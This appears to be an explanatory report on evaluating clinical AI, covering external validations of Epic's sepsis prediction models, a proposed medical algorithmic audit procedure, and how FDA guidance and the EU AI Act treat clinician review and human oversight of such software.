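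In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert level the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

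Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis under Epic's definition of sepsis, but objects that the definition relies on billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis begins. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model could score well by predicting cases they had already recognized.

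*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs for the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in later tests elsewhere.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) checked it in live use at four US health systems, with data from 227,091 patient visits. All four had adjusted the model before switching it on. The researchers compared the systems at the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

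| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied so much between sites that a hospital using another's alert threshold could miss many cases or send its staff far too many alerts.

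The last row matters because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Many of these patients were probably ill enough on arrival for staff to recognise the problem anyway.

The AUCs in the table are based on one prediction per hospital visit, but a nurse has to respond to individual alerts. The researchers checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each high score. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions without making the remaining alerts more accurate.

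Wong, Currey and colleagues also acknowledge the feedback problem. The new version's alerts may have prompted cultures and antibiotics, which would have made it look more accurate than it was. The old version was running silently by then, so this bias would favour the new version in the comparison. The researchers would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the switch. This is somewhat reassuring, but the overall rate could stay the same even if doctors ordered more tests for flagged patients and fewer for others.

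The evaluation didn't measure whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Because results vary this much between hospitals, each hospital has good reason to do its own audit. Liu and colleagues adapted a general AI auditing method into a procedure that developers and hospitals can follow, and illustrated it with software that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

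1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the software is for, what benefit they expect and which errors must never happen. For the hip software, one expected benefit was faster admission and surgery.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from the patient's data to the clinician's decision and list what could go wrong along it. They rank these risks by severity, frequency and how likely staff are to catch the failure in time. The hip audit scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day).
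3. **Collecting materials.** They gather earlier test results, descriptions of the data and, if possible, access to the model, or at least a way to submit new cases and see the outputs.
4. **Testing.** They look for features that the errors share, compare groups of patients and try difficult cases on purpose.
5. **Reflection.** They decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the software, report what they found and plan the next audit.

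The hip software was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. An auditor looked through the errors and found more patients with abnormal bones or joints than expected. Nobody had labelled these patients in the data, so the auditor had to find and label all of them to calculate the group's error rate, which was 50%.

A hospital that can't retrain such a model could have a radiologist check every result for these patients, or stop using the model for them. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding a group may create a two-tier service if those patients then get worse care.

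The testing step is harder for sepsis dosing because nobody can be certain which recommendations were wrong. A hospital would have to rely on weaker evidence of error, such as broken safety rules, reports of harm, and overrides that reviewers classed as model errors.

The procedure is still a proposal, and the hip example doesn't show that hospitals have fewer accidents when they adopt it. It also needs people who understand medicine, statistics and software, and there are few of them. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share the work.

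### What US and EU rules assume

The US exemption from device regulation depends partly on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA's current nonbinding guidance, dated January 29, 2026, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It recommends telling clinicians what inputs the software uses, how its developers built and validated it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing or unexpected.

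The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the independent review condition because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for the review and because people rely more on automated suggestions under time pressure. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing on the changes, FDA officials explain that the agency now considers urgency only under this condition. It previously also considered urgency under a separate condition about supporting the clinician's judgement.

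The guidance includes many examples, four of which are close to the systems discussed here.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Analyses a patient's information and alerts staff to sepsis | Medical device, because the alert is specific and urgent |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without fully disclosing its inputs or the main reasons | Medical device, because the clinician can't review the basis |
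| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | No enforcement of device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Medical device |

A sepsis dosing system like the AI Clinician would almost certainly count as a device, since it recommends a specific treatment for an urgent decision. Antibiotic software is harder to classify. Several drugs are often appropriate, and software that ranks them could qualify for the exemption if clinicians can review the reasons for the ranking. The same software probably wouldn't qualify if it were intended for patients with septic shock.

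The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which Alu and Oluwadare expect to include most clinical AI. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output and override it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the United States, software that clinicians can review may escape device regulation, whereas in the EU, human oversight is an extra duty for software that is already regulated.

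These EU duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, now in force, delays them. The law firm Taylor Wessing says they will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply sooner, from December 2, 2027. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, had wanted the AI requirements to apply only through existing device law. Lawmakers rejected this, so makers will have to comply with both sets of rules.

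### Whether a busy clinician can do the review

An intensive care doctor with 12 patients would receive 36 recommendations in a 12-hour shift if the software made a new one for each patient every four hours. Physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, and at that speed 36 recommendations would take just over an hour. Five minutes is still very little time to examine the evidence behind a dose, but spending that long on each recommendation would take three hours.

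Clinicians who have the information may still not use it or spot the flaw, as the experiments with explanations showed. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A convincing test would include wrong recommendations and measure how often clinicians working at normal speed reject them.

A clinician can realistically check facts about the patient. They can notice within seconds that the lactate value is eight hours old, or that the patient has an allergy the software doesn't list. They can't work out during a ward round whether the training data included enough similar patients, or whether the model has drifted since last year, so the developer and the hospital's auditors have to answer those questions before the recommendation reaches the screen.

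Provider groups are asking the FDA to put more of the responsibility for generative AI devices on the companies that develop them, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA (2026) had asked for views on such devices in August, including how to monitor them after release. The agency plans to draft advice on generative AI and finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

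The provider groups are right that a doctor can't validate a model at the bedside. The developer needs the hospital's help to monitor the model, because the hospital holds the records of what clinicians did with its advice and what happened to their patients.
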